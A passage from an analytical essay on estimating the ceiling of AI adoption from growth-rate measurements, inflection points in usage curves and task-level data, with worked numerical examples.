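Growth rates at two levels of automation are enough to draw the line and find where it reaches zero, but early measurements are too close together to locate that point reliably. Suppose the true ceiling is 75%, and a forecaster measures growth correctly at 10% automation but is off by 2 percentage points at 20%. The estimated ceiling is 57% if the second measurement is too low and more than 100% if it is too high. A measurement at 50% would make the estimate much more reliable.

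Another sign is the point where use stops gaining speed. On this curve, use gains the most percentage points a year when it is at half the ceiling, so a peak in growth at 37.5% use would indicate a ceiling of 75%. Microsoft's series is too short and irregular to locate that peak. In the Global North, use grew at a rate of 3.6 points a year between the two halves of 2025, then 7.5, then 5.2. If the drop to 5.2 meant that growth had peaked, the ceiling would be a little over 50%, but use in Singapore is already at 64.3%.

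A ceiling that blocks only the hardest tasks does not show in the overall curve until total use levels off. Data on separate tasks could reveal it long before then. For example, AI use might rise quickly in insurance offices but stay at zero for a kind of decision that the law reserves for people.

A flat line doesn't prove that a ceiling is permanent. In the running example, A arrives on time in year 2 and B fails to arrive in year 3. If B is still missing in year 5, the forecaster knows only that B is at least two years late, or that a stretch beginning at A has a k of at least 3. A longer wait raises both minimums without ruling out a later arrival. The evidence for a ceiling is much stronger if use stays flat while AI keeps getting cheaper and more capable, and if use keeps rising in places without the suspected friction. If use rises past its old level after a government lifts a ban,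 the ban was the ceiling. If use stays where it was, something else is holding it back.
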